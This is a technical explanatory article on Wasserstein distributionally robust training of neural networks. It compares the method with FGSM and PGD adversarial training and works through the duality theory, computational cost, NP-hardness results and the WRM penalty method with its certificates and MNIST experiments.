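# Wasserstein distributionally robust training of deep neural networks: computational cost and one-step approximations

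## What distributionally robust training asks for, and what adversarial training costs

Distributionally robust training fits a machine-learning model to the worst data distribution within a set distance of the training data, while ordinary training fits it to the training data alone. The distance is often the Wasserstein metric, which measures how far data points must move to turn one distribution into another. Nobody can compute the worst distribution exactly for a neural network, so practical methods approximate it, and they vary widely in the computation they need and the guarantees they provide. They are usually compared with adversarial training, an older defence that trains a network on deliberately altered examples and is mathematically a special case of the distributional problem.

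### Ordinary training and small changes to the input

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Take n training examples, each an input xᵢ (an image, say) with a label yᵢ, and a loss function ℓ that is large when a model with parameters θ gets the example wrong. ERM picks the parameters with the smallest average loss:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

ERM works very well for inputs that resemble the training set, but it doesn't constrain the loss a short distance away from each example, where the loss can be very high. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports results for an image classifier trained with ERM on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The classifier labelled 95.01% of the test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.00% under an attack that shifted each colour value by at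 most 8 levels out of 255.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the problem to the way small changes add up. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. If every value with a positive weight rises slightly and every value with a negative weight falls slightly, all the changes increase the sum. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). Shifting each value by 8/255 of the full range in the worst direction moves the sum by about 96 times the average size of a weight. When the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically moves by less than twice that average if the weights are of similar size.

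Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. One of their networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, misclassified 89.4% of the images they altered in this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on randomly perturbed digits only lowered the error rate to 86.2%, as one would expect if the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

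Deliberate attacks show this weakness most clearly, but it is not limited to them. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) describes ERM as sensitive to distribution shift, the common situation in which the data a model receives in use differ from its training data.

### Adversarial training as a minimum of a maximum

The obvious repair is to train on the altered inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their work on a single objective that does this, in which each example may move by at most δ:

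min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max { ℓ(θ; x′, yᵢ) : ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ δ }

Here x′ is the altered input, and the bars measure the size of the change, usually as the largest change to any one input value. The maximum, or inner problem, is an attack on the current network, and the minimum is the training. The formulation is appealing because, if the inner maximum is small enough, no change of size δ or less can fool the network, even one produced by an attack nobody has invented yet.

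The inner maximum is hard to compute because the loss of a deep network has many local maxima as a function of the input. Training therefore uses an attack to find an input with high loss, in the hope that this loss is close to the maximum.

The cheapest such attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. Run the example forward through the network to get the loss, then run backward to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, meaning how fast the loss rises as each input value rises. Discard the sizes of these numbers, keep their signs, and move every input value by the full δ in the direction of its sign:

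x′ = x + δ · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ; x, y))

FGSM training then updates the network's parameters on x′ in place of x. FGSM treats the loss as linear near x, and a linear function is largest at the corner of the permitted region given by the signs of the gradient. FGSM therefore finds the true maximum for logistic regression. For a deep network, it is only as good as the linear approximation over a distance δ, and FGSM training can fail abruptly, after which multi-step attacks defeat the network.

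Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps:

1. Start from a random point within δ of x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move every input value by a small step along the gradient's sign.
3. Bring any value that has moved further than δ from its original back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been K steps in all, then update the network on the final point.

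Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 PGD steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST. Their MNIST network trained with ERM fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under FGSM. After PGD training, it kept 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network was less accurate, with 87.3% on unaltered test images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

Mądry and colleagues also tested whether PGD gets close to the worst point by restarting it 100,000 times from random positions around each of several images. The local peaks it found were far apart but had very similar losses. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, though they concede that it does not rule out an isolated, much higher peak. Nine years later, Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, still call PGD training the de facto standard.

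### The Wasserstein distance and the ball around the data

Adversarial training moves each example separately. The distributional version moves the dataset as a whole, which requires a distance between datasets.

Think of the training set as a distribution P of mass, with 1/n of the total sitting at each example. Turning P into another distribution Q means carrying mass from place to place, and a transport plan (mathematicians call it a coupling) specifies how much goes from each point to each other point. The Wasserstein distance of order p charges dᵖ for moving a unit of mass a distance d, takes the cheapest plan, and undoes the power at the end:

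Wₚ(P, Q) = ( min over plans π of the average of d(z, z′)ᵖ under π )^(1/p)

Suppose four examples sit on a line at 0, 10, 20 and 30, each with a quarter of the mass, and Q has a quarter of its mass at each of 0, 10, 20 and 32. The optimal plan moves the last quarter from 30 to 32 and leaves the rest in place. The distance of order 1 is ¼ × 2 = 0.5, and the distance of order 2 is the square root of ¼ × 2², which is 1. Other plans also produce Q, such as moving the mass at 20 to 32 and the mass at 30 to 20, but they require more movement, and the distance is calculated from the optimal plan only. As the order p grows, long movements count for more, and in the limit p = ∞ the distance is the longest movement in the optimal plan, which here is 2.

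The Wasserstein ball of radius δ is the set of all distributions within distance δ of P. Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation (Wasserstein DRO) picks the parameters that do best against the worst member of the ball:

min over θ of max { average of ℓ(θ; x, y) under Q : Wₚ(P, Q) ≤ δ }

For image classification, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, treat moving probability mass from one label to another as moving it an infinite distance, so the adversary can alter a picture of a cat but cannot change its label to "dog".

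The choice of distance determines which distributions count as close. Another branch of DRO uses measures such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how much probability two distributions assign to the same points. Such a ball around the four examples can contain a distribution with 40% of its mass at 30 and 20% at each of the others, but not one with any mass at 32, because the original has none there. Reweighting can therefore raise the importance of hard or rare examples but can't produce new ones. A Wasserstein ball can include mass at 32, because moving a little mass there from 30 changes the distance only slightly. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, give this as the reason a Wasserstein ball offers, in a sense, robustness to unseen data. How useful that is depends on whether d captures the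 similarities that matter. Differences in pixel values capture them only crudely, and Mądry and colleagues name better measures of perceptual similarity as a direction for research.

### Pointwise and distributional attacks

Setting p = ∞ gives ordinary adversarial training. The distance is then the furthest that any mass moves, so staying within δ means that no mass moves further than δ. Each example has its own limit, so the maximum splits into one problem per example, a pointwise attack, and the objective becomes the one Mądry and colleagues studied.

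When p is finite, the adversary must keep the mean of the p-th powers of the movements at or below δᵖ. In the four-point example with p = 2 and δ = 1, it may move all four points by 1, or move one point by 2 and leave the others in place. An attack that can divide movement unevenly among the points is called a distributional attack.

Staib and Jegelka's 2017 paper *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* proved that the distributional adversary is at least as strong as the pointwise one at equal δ. If the pointwise adversary moves every example to its highest-loss position within δ, the mean of the p-th powers of the distances moved is at most δᵖ, so the altered dataset lies inside the Wasserstein ball. The distributional adversary could also choose that dataset, and may find one with a higher loss. At p = ∞ the two adversaries are equally strong.

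A distributional attack is stronger than a pointwise attack at the same δ because it can divide its movement unevenly among the examples. Suppose four examples lie at distances 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 5 from the point at which the classifier changes its answer, with δ = 1 again. A pointwise attack flips two of them. A distributional attack of order 2 has a total of 4 units of squared movement, and flipping the first three examples takes just over 0.25 + 0.25 + 1.44 = 1.94. In their 2023 paper, Bai and colleagues also describe an attacker that moves images near the decision boundary only a little and saves the rest of the movement for images further away. Pointwise and distributional results at the same δ therefore measure robustness to attacks of different strength.

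Staib and Jegelka also suggested that distributionally robust training might improve performance on new data. By the triangle inequality, if the true population lies within δ₁ of the training set, then a model that does well on every distribution within δ₁ + δ₂ of the training set also does well against every pointwise attack of size δ₂ on the population. This argument does not give the size of δ₁ for a real image dataset.

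Staib and Jegelka's experiments gave the idea less support. They built a one-step method that linearises the loss on each batch and divides the batch's movement budget among the examples by a closed formula, as well as a multi-step version. They then tested MNIST networks against a 15-step pointwise attack. ERM did worst, as expected. The one-step distributional method performed comparably to the slower method of Sinha and colleagues, but multi-step pointwise training did best, and FGSM training matched the multi-step distributional method. Staib and Jegelka suggested that their algorithms may have fallen short of the worst distribution, or that training against the stronger adversary may have reduced pointwise robustness. The test attack was also pointwise, which favours networks trained against pointwise attacks. As predicted, when they raised p from 2 to 7, the individual budgets clustered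 around the common value of 0.1 and the results approached those of FGSM training.

### Counting the cost in gradient passes

Nearly all the computation in these methods is in gradient passes, each of which runs the network forward and backward once on a batch of examples. ERM takes one pass per batch, to update the parameters. FGSM training takes two, because it computes the input gradient first. PGD training with K steps takes K + 1.

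The count works because computing the gradient with respect to the input takes about as much computation as computing the gradient with respect to the parameters, as Shafahi and colleagues point out. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, count in epochs, or full passes through the training set, and say that one epoch of FGSM training takes as much computation as two of standard training. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) uses the same count for networks that predict how an environment will change. In that paper, PGD with two or three steps took three and four times as much computation as ERM, respectively, and did not consistently outperform FGSM.

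Measured training times roughly match the count. Shafahi and colleagues report 780 minutes for ERM on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for seven-step PGD training, a ratio of 6.9 compared with the count's 8. Pan and Yao, who ran every method on one codebase, measured 1,996 seconds for FGSM training and 6,954 seconds for PGD training.

Clock times from different papers are a much worse guide to computational cost than the number of passes. Wong and colleagues compare a reported 4,966 minutes for seven-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 with 69 minutes for their own run. Both runs took eight passes per batch, but theirs used a different network, a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. The "free" training of Shafahi and colleagues does reduce the number of passes, to one per update, by computing the weight and input gradients in a single backward run and reusing each batch several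 times.

When a paper claims that its method is as fast as adversarial training, that can mean two passes per batch, as in FGSM training, or about ten, as in PGD training with a typical number of steps. For a network that takes a day to train with ERM, this is the difference between two days and about ten. Both usages go back to 2017. Staib and Jegelka described their one-step method, which takes two passes, as being as fast as FGSM. Sinha and colleagues reported running times 5 to 10 times those of ERM and said this matched other adversarial training procedures. Some later work uses more passes than either. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) runs a 20-step distributional attack inside training, which takes at least 21 passes per batch, but uses it only to fine-tune networks that are already robust.

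## Why the exact problem cannot be solved for neural networks

The inner problem of Wasserstein DRO is a search over the infinitely many distributions in the ball. A duality theorem replaces this search with one maximisation per training example and the choice of a single number, λ. For simple models, both can be solved by hand. For a neural network, the maximisations are too hard to solve exactly, and the right λ depends on the whole dataset.

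### Replacing the search with a price

For the Wasserstein distance of order 2, the theorem is:

max { average of ℓ(θ; x, y) under Q : W₂(P, Q) ≤ δ } = min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λδ² + (1/n) Σᵢ max over z of { ℓ(θ; z, yᵢ) − λ‖z − xᵢ‖² } ]

The left side is the worst-case loss. On the right, the adversary may move an example any distance, but λ times the squared distance is subtracted from the loss. The maximum over z finds the position where this penalized loss is highest, and the sum averages the results over the dataset. The term λδ² adds back the penalty for the movement that the ball allows. The minimum selects the λ at which the adversary gains nothing by moving examples more, or less, than the ball allows.

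Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2018) and Zhao and Guan (2018) proved the theorem for order 1 and finite datasets. Blanchet and Murthy (2019) and Gao and Kleywegt (2023) extended it to other transport costs and to arbitrary starting distributions. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) gives this history and a short proof. The theorem holds if δ is above zero and the loss at a point is never lower than the values it approaches nearby, even if the loss is not convex or smooth.

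One half of the proof shows that the right side is at least as large as the worst-case loss for every λ ≥ 0. Let Q be any distribution in the ball. The penalty for moving the data to Q is at most λδ², so subtracting the penalty from the expected loss under Q and then adding λδ² gives at least the original expected loss. Removing the limit on movement can only raise the maximum of this quantity. Without the limit, each example can be moved independently to the point that maximizes its loss minus its penalty, which gives the right side.

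The other half shows that some λ makes the two sides equal. Let V(u) be the highest loss the adversary can reach with a mean squared movement of at most u. If the adversary mixes two distributions equally, the loss is the average of their losses, and the mean squared movement is at most the average of their mean squared movements. So V is concave, even when the loss is not. A concave curve has a straight line that touches it at u = δ² and lies on or above it everywhere else. If λ is the slope of that line, the adversary gains nothing from a mean squared movement above or below δ², so the two sides are equal. The best λ is thus the rate at which the worst-case loss grows with the squared radius.

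### A case worked in full

In an example with δ = 0.5, the loss is x² and the data are single numbers with mean square 1. The average loss under ERM is 1.

For one example x, the adversary maximises z² − λ(z − x)². If λ is below 1, the loss grows faster than the cost and the maximum is infinite. If λ is above 1, setting the derivative to zero gives z = λx/(λ − 1), and the value there is λx²/(λ − 1). Because the mean square is 1, averaging over the dataset leaves λ/(λ − 1), and the quantity to minimise is

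0.25λ + λ/(λ − 1)

Its derivative is 0.25 − 1/(λ − 1)², which is zero at λ = 3. The worst-case loss is 0.75 + 1.5 = 2.25.

At λ = 3, every x moves to 1.5x, so large values move further than small ones. Suppose the dataset is just 0.2 and 1.4, whose mean square is 1. The adversary moves them to 0.3 and 2.1. The squared movements are 0.01 and 0.49, with a mean of exactly 0.25, and the average loss is (0.09 + 4.41)/2 = 2.25. A pointwise attack would move each value by 0.5, to 0.7 and 1.9, and the average loss would be only 2.05.

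### Linear models and some convex losses

The problem is even easier for a linear loss w·x. With a penalty of λ times the squared distance moved, the worst-case attack moves every example by w/(2λ), which raises the loss, net of the penalty, by ‖w‖²/(4λ). Minimising λδ² + ‖w‖²/(4λ) over λ gives λ = ‖w‖/(2δ), so the worst-case loss is the ordinary average plus δ‖w‖. Every example moves by exactly δ because the slope is the same everywhere, so distributional and pointwise attacks coincide.

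Real classifiers don't use a linear loss, but a similar formula holds for some convex losses at order 1. According to a result in Kuhn and colleagues, the worst-case loss is at most the average loss plus δ times the steepest slope of the loss. The two are equal if the loss is convex and inputs may take any value. In logistic regression, the steepest slope is the norm of the weight vector, so distributionally robust training is ERM with δ‖w‖ added to the loss. (If distance means the largest change to any one input coordinate, the norm is the sum of the absolute weights.) The adversary approaches this worst case by moving ever smaller amounts of mass ever further, to where the loss is steepest. At order 2 this no longer helps, because the constraint uses the square of the distance.

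The convex cases are fragile. Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, combined an order-1 ball with pointwise attacks on logistic regression and still obtained a tractable convex problem. They then required the distribution to lie in a second ball as well, centred on an auxiliary dataset, and proved that the new problem is NP-hard. (A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve a long list of notoriously difficult problems, from scheduling to logic puzzles.)

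Changing the loss can also destroy convexity. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, kept the classifier linear but used a loss that counts mistakes. Their problem reduces to minimising a penalty on the weights plus a "ramp" loss, which rises in a straight line and then goes flat. This objective is non-convex, although standard descent methods appeared to find its global minimum in their experiments. They also proved that, for one class of symmetric distributions, the global minimum is the only stationary point.

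The most general exact result covers any loss that is the maximum of finitely many concave functions. Kuhn and colleagues give a finite convex program for the worst-case loss, with at least one unknown vector for every pair of an example and a concave function. The maximum of enough concave functions can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, but a neural network would need too many for the program to be practical. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so even 1,000 concave functions would mean about 150 billion unknowns, and the program would have to be solved again after every change to the network. The survey describes exact reformulations as unavailable for losses outside this class.

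### The maximum for each example

The duality theorem still holds for a neural network, but using it requires computing the maximum over z for each example. This is hard because a network's loss has many peaks, and subtracting a quadratic cost does not necessarily remove them.

Sinha and colleagues include a proof that finding the highest peak is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They credit the core of the argument to Katz and colleagues. It starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. Given a list of m clauses such as "A or B or not C", is there a way to set the variables to true or false that satisfies all of them? The idea is to build a network whose output is high only at an answer. One such network works as follows:

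1. Give each variable an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). "Not A" is then 1 minus the input for A.
2. For each clause, add up its three terms and cap the total at 1. A ReLU does this, because the smaller of 1 and s equals 1 − ReLU(1 − s). With inputs of 0 and 1, the result is 1 exactly when the clause is true.
3. For each input, compute its distance to the nearer of 0 and 1, which also takes one ReLU. This punishes answers such as "half true".
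4. Output the sum of the clause values minus the sum of these distances.

The output reaches m only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true. Anyone who could find the maximum output over the box of inputs could therefore solve 3-SAT by checking whether that maximum equals m.

A pointwise attack searches this box. Sinha and colleagues also apply the result to the penalised maximum, and the same network can be used to show why. If the training example is at the centre of the box, with every input at ½, all the corners are equally far away and incur the same penalty. Multiplying the output by any number larger than λ then makes a corner that satisfies every clause, if one exists, the best point in the box.

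NP-hardness concerns the hardest possible networks, and the maximization may be much easier for trained ones. When Mądry and colleagues ran restarts, the peaks they found had very similar losses, which suggests that it often is. But gradient ascent loses the guarantee that exact maxima provide, which is that the right side of the duality formula is an upper bound on the worst-case loss for every λ. If gradient ascent stops at a lower peak, the formula can give a value below the true worst case, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error.

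### When a high price would make it easy

The maximum is easy to find when λ is large enough. The cost λ‖z − x‖² curves upwards at a rate of 2λ. If the gradient of the loss has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance, the loss curves upwards at a rate of at most L. When λ exceeds L/2, the cost curves upwards faster than the loss everywhere, so loss minus cost has a single peak and gradient ascent finds it. In the x² example L is 2, so the threshold for a finite maximum was λ = 1.

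Using this requires knowing L. A ReLU network generally has no finite L, because its gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. Networks with smooth units can have one, but computing it is also hard. Even the steepest slope of the loss, which involves only first derivatives, is NP-hard to compute for some convex losses, according to Kuhn and colleagues. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues cite work by Virmaux and Scaman showing that the steepest slope is also NP-hard to compute for neural networks, with loose upper bounds of up to about 10⁶ for AlexNet, a standard image classifier. They expect L, which involves second derivatives, to be at least as hard to bound, and often harder.

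A loose bound on L is safe but nearly useless, because it makes λ so large that the adversary barely alters the data. At the peak, the slope of the loss equals the slope of the cost, so the example has moved by the size of the loss gradient divided by 2λ. Suppose the only available bound on L were 10⁶ and the gradient at the peak had size 1. With a λ large enough to guarantee a single peak, the example would move by less than one millionth, while one colour level in an image is about 0.004. Training on such small changes would be close to ERM. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues conclude that any λ giving a reasonably powerful adversary is far below L and leaves the maximization problem non-concave.

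### One budget for the whole dataset

Pointwise adversarial training must also maximize a non-concave function, but it limits each example's movement separately, so it doesn't need to search for λ. When p is finite, the examples share one limit, so how far one should move depends on how much moving the others would increase the loss.

The dependence is clearest with Ho-Nguyen and Wright's mistake-counting loss. They show that, for a fixed classifier, the worst-case error rate is the answer to a fractional knapsack problem, which means filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable goods when items can be cut into pieces. Every mistake counts equally, so the adversary flips the examples that need the least movement first and continues until it reaches the limit on total movement.

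The four examples from the previous section are at distances 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 5 from the point where the classifier changes its answer. With p = 2 and δ = 1, the adversary has 4 units of squared movement. Flipping the first three examples uses 1.94 units and leaves 2.06. Flipping the fourth requires 25, so the adversary can move only about 8% of its mass, and the worst-case error rate is 3.08/4, or 77%. The best λ is 1/25 = 0.04, or one mistake per 25 units, because the adversary uses its last units on the fourth example.

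Now suppose that a parameter update improves the classifier on the first two examples, increasing their distance from 0.5 to 1.3. Flipping either one now uses 1.69 of the adversary's budget. The adversary flips the example at 1.2, one of the pair, and about half the probability mass of the other, which exhausts the budget. The worst-case error rate falls to 63% and the best λ rises from 0.04 to 0.59. The adversary no longer moves any of the fourth example, although that example has not changed. Examples can be split under other losses too, since Kuhn and colleagues report that a worst-case distribution for n examples may need n + 1 points.

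Once the costs are known, filling the knapsack takes only a sort. Minimising over λ in the duality formula is also easy, because the objective is convex in that one number. λ is too low if the mean squared movement is above δ², and too high if it is below. But measuring the mean squared movement takes a maximisation for every example in the dataset. With CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, seven gradient steps per example and ten trial values of λ, finding λ before one parameter update would take about 27,000 gradient passes, compared with one for ERM. Starting from the previous λ would save most of the trials, but a single check still takes over 2,700 passes and has to be repeated after the next update.

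Computing λ from each batch takes far less computation but solves a different problem. In the x² example, the best λ for the pair 0.2 and 1.4 is 3. If each number forms its own batch with δ = 0.5, the best values are 1.4 and 3.8, and each number moves by 0.5. This is the pointwise attack, with its lower loss of 2.05. Larger batches recover some of the difference because the budget can move between examples within a batch. The budget still cannot move between batches, so the average loss over batches never exceeds the true worst-case loss.

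For a network, the two difficulties also make each other worse. Finding how far an example must move before its predicted class changes requires a non-concave search. If gradient ascent misses small perturbations that raise the loss on a few examples, the λ computed from its results is wrong for all the others as well. Fixing λ in advance, as Sinha and colleagues did, lets each example be handled separately again, but one can then no longer choose δ and must measure it afterwards.

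## The 2017 penalty method: an adversary weak enough to solve

Sinha and colleagues call their fixed-λ method WRM. If the penalty λ is large enough, gradient ascent provably finds the adversary's best perturbation, and WRM has a convergence theorem and a certificate (a computed upper bound on the worst-case loss). With a smaller λ, the same code still runs, but the proofs no longer apply. Most of the disagreement about WRM is over whether useful networks meet this condition on λ.

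### Training at a fixed price

With λ fixed, the term λδ² in the duality formula is a constant and has no effect on which parameters are best. Training minimises what is left, the average over the dataset of a penalised loss:

φ(θ; x, y) = max over z of { ℓ(θ; z, y) − λ‖z − x‖² }

One update goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training examples and start each z at its own x.
2. Move each z by a small multiple of ∇ℓ(θ; z, y) − 2λ(z − x), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input. Do this K times.
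3. Update θ with the gradient of the loss at the final points.

In step 2, the loss gradient pushes the point away from x, and the transport cost pulls it back more strongly the further it has moved. PGD instead sets a hard limit on distance that is the same for every example. WRM moves an example further where the loss is steep than where it is flat, which makes the attack distributional.

Step 3 treats the final points as fixed, although they depend on θ. This is valid at an exact peak. A small change in θ shifts the peak slightly, but the loss minus the cost is flat in z there, so the shift barely affects its value. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of φ with respect to θ is then the gradient of the loss at the peak, provided there is a single highest peak. If two peaks tie, a tiny change in θ can move the adversary from one to the other, and φ has a kink.

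### Why a high price leaves one peak

Write g(z) for the loss minus the cost. L limits how fast the loss gradient changes, so the loss at a point z′ is at most its linear approximation from z plus (L/2)‖z′ − z‖². The cost is exactly quadratic, so at z′ it equals its linear approximation from z plus λ‖z′ − z‖². Subtracting one from the other gives

g(z′) ≤ g(z) + ∇g(z)·(z′ − z) − (λ − L/2)‖z′ − z‖²

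When λ is above L/2, the last term is negative, so g lies below each of its tangent planes by a margin that grows with the squared distance. This property is called strong concavity. At a peak z, the gradient ∇g(z) is zero, so g(z′) is below g(z) by at least (λ − L/2)‖z′ − z‖² at every other point z′. There is therefore only one peak, and gradient ascent cannot stop anywhere else.

Sinha and colleagues state the condition as γ ≥ L, which looks twice as strict. Their theorem covers any transport cost that is 1-strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at a rate of at least 1, and the standard example is half the squared distance. A penalty of γ on half the squared distance equals a penalty of γ/2 on the full squared distance, so λ = γ/2 and the two thresholds agree. (At exact equality g is concave but may have a flat top, so strong concavity needs λ strictly above L/2.) Their experiments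 use the full squared distance, so there γ equals λ, and γ ≥ L is sufficient but twice what the proof needs.

The same argument shows how quickly the ascent converges. If the multiple in step 2 is 1/(2λ), the update simplifies to

z ← x + ∇ℓ(θ; z, y)/(2λ)

Each update multiplies the distance between any two points by at most L/(2λ), so the distance to the peak shrinks by at least that factor at every step. At λ = L the distance at least halves each time, and 15 steps divide it by at least 32,768. At λ = 0.55L, just above the threshold, the same 15 steps guarantee only a reduction to about a quarter. In the earlier example with loss x² and λ = 3, a data point x moves to 1.33x, then 1.44x, then 1.48x, approaching 1.5x. Methods that need less computation use the one-step version, which stops after the first move.

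The proof also needs a cost that curves in every direction. The usual measure in attack benchmarks, the largest change to any one input value, doesn't provide one. Its square depends only on the value that changed most, so the cost is flat in the other directions and can't cancel the curvature of the loss there. Sinha and colleagues give a separate algorithm for this cost and describe it as a heuristic.

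### How errors in the attack carry over to training

In practice the ascent stops after K steps, a little short of the peak. The convergence theorem allows for this. Let F be the expected value of φ, and let ε be the most by which any inner search falls short of its maximum. With a suitable constant step size, after T updates of the network,

average of E‖∇F(θ)‖² ≤ a/√T + 2b²ε/(2λ − L)

The left side is the expected squared gradient of the training objective, averaged over the updates. It would be zero at a stationary point. The constant a depends on the quality of the starting parameters, the noise from sampling examples and the smoothness of the objective. The constant b is how fast the parameter gradient changes with the input.

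Training 100 times as long divides the first term by 10 but does not change the second. The second term arises because a search that stops ε below the maximum value can end up to √(2ε/(2λ − L)) away from the true maximizer, which causes an error in the parameter gradient of up to b times that distance. Both terms grow without bound as λ falls towards L/2, since a also grows.

The 1/√T rate matches that of stochastic gradient descent on ordinary smooth non-convex problems. Both results guarantee a point where the gradient is small, but that point may be a poor local minimum.

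Extra inner steps can make ε arbitrarily small, but only when λ is above L/2. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove a related bound that does not need this condition but assumes the loss is convex in θ, which excludes neural networks. In their bound, the final objective exceeds the best possible value by at most the average inner error plus a term that shrinks with training. If the attack keeps stopping at a local maximum below the global one, taking more steps does not remove the inner error.

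### A certificate, and a radius measured afterwards

The duality formula gives an upper bound for every λ, including one that is wrong for the radius in question. For any network and any δ,

worst-case loss within δ ≤ λδ² + average of φ

WRM has already computed φ, so evaluating the bound takes almost no extra work. The bound is linear in δ² and equals the true worst-case value at one radius.

In the x² example, with data of mean square 1, the true worst-case loss is (1 + δ)². At λ = 3 the average of φ is 1.5, so the certificate is 1.5 + 3δ². The certificate equals the true worst-case loss at δ = 0.5, where both are 2.25. It is higher than the true loss at δ = 0 (1.5 versus 1) and at δ = 1 (4.5 versus 4).

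The radius at which the two agree is the one the adversary actually used. Take the final positions zᵢ, average their squared distances from the original examples, and take the square root:

δ̂² = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − xᵢ‖²

At this radius, λδ̂² adds back exactly the cost that φ subtracted, and the certificate equals the average loss at the perturbed points. Those points form a distribution inside the ball of radius δ̂, so the worst-case loss can't be lower than that either. (Sinha and colleagues report ρ, which is the squared quantity δ̂². A ρ of 0.25 is a radius of 0.5.)

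The user of WRM picks λ and learns the radius δ̂ only after training, and the relation between the two varies a good deal. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, trained a variant that adds random noise to the inputs and reported the radius for each λ. At λ = 1.5 it was 0.34 on MNIST, 0.57 and 0.92 for two networks on CIFAR-10, and 0.93 on Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of photographs. The radius varies because each example moves by the loss gradient at its final position divided by 2λ, so networks with flatter losses get smaller radii at the same λ. Robust training flattens the loss, so the radius also changes while the network trains. Anyone who needs a particular δ has to train, measure δ̂, adjust λ and train again.

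The certificate so far covers only the training set. Sinha and colleagues extend it to the population by adding an error term. The resulting bound holds with high probability for all parameters, radii and penalty weights at once. They prove in the same way that the radius measured on the training set is close to the population radius.

The error term scales with √(d/n), where d is the number of model parameters and n is the number of training examples. With a million parameters and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, √(d/n) is about 4 before any constants, while a classifier that guesses among ten digits at random has an average loss of 2.3. The paper acknowledges that these bounds may be too large for security-critical uses, and its plotted certificates leave out the error term.

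Their alternative is to compute the certificate on a test set. This version needs no statistical term and also bounds the loss under any pointwise attack of the same radius, but it covers only perturbations of those test images. Like the training version, it depends on finding the true maximum for each example.

### Experiments on rings and digits

The first experiment used points in the plane, labelled by whether they lie inside or outside a circle of radius √2. Sinha and colleagues removed the points near the circle to leave a wide gap, after which 70% of the data was in the inner class. They trained a tiny network with hidden layers of four and two units, once with ReLUs and once with exponential linear units (ELUs). ELUs are smooth where ReLUs have a sharp corner, so L can be finite for the ELU network. With λ = 2, the inner problem was strongly concave over the training data for the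 ELU network, but the ReLU network had no such guarantee.

A robust boundary should lie towards the outer edge of the gap, because most of the points that an adversary could push across it come from inside. With both ELUs and ReLUs, WRM moved the boundary further outwards than ERM or training against a one-step pointwise attack with the measured radius. WRM's boundary was nearly circular with ELUs, while all three methods gave lopsided boundaries with ReLUs. The certificate for the ELU network was almost tight near the measured radius. These results clearly illustrate what the theory predicts, but they come from pictures of very small networks.

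The MNIST experiment used a network with three convolutional layers and ELUs, with λ set to 0.04 times the average norm of an image, or about 0.37. It compared WRM with ERM, one-step training, its iterated version and PGD training. Every iterative method used 15 inner steps, and the pointwise methods used WRM's measured radius as their perturbation limit. All the networks had at least 99% accuracy on unaltered test images.

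Every adversarially trained network beat ERM under PGD attacks, and WRM did best, whether the attacks were measured by Euclidean distance or by the largest change to a pixel. WRM's loss was also much flatter. When Sinha and colleagues ran the same penalised attack on each network, the average squared distance the images moved differed by orders of magnitude between training methods and was smallest for WRM. They also strengthened the attack on single digits until each network made a mistake. WRM's mistakes tended to look reasonable to a person, because the altered image had begun to resemble the predicted digit.

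The inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the MNIST training images, which leaves about 1,200 without the guarantee. The paper proposes checking concavity by computing the curvature of the loss at each training example, but acknowledges that this check is approximate. Concavity has to hold everywhere the ascent might go, and curvature at the starting point does not establish that.

WRM lost this advantage under stronger attacks. With λ halved, the inner problem was no longer strongly concave for more than 10% of the images, and the differences between methods became less apparent. In another comparison, the rival methods trained against attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel. WRM matched them when the attacks used in training were small. When those attacks were large, WRM still did better on unaltered images and against imperceptible attacks, but worse against large attacks,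 especially the kind the rivals had trained on. WRM also did worse than multi-step pointwise training in Staib and Jegelka's test. Its lead on MNIST therefore seems to depend on the size of the attack and how that size is measured.

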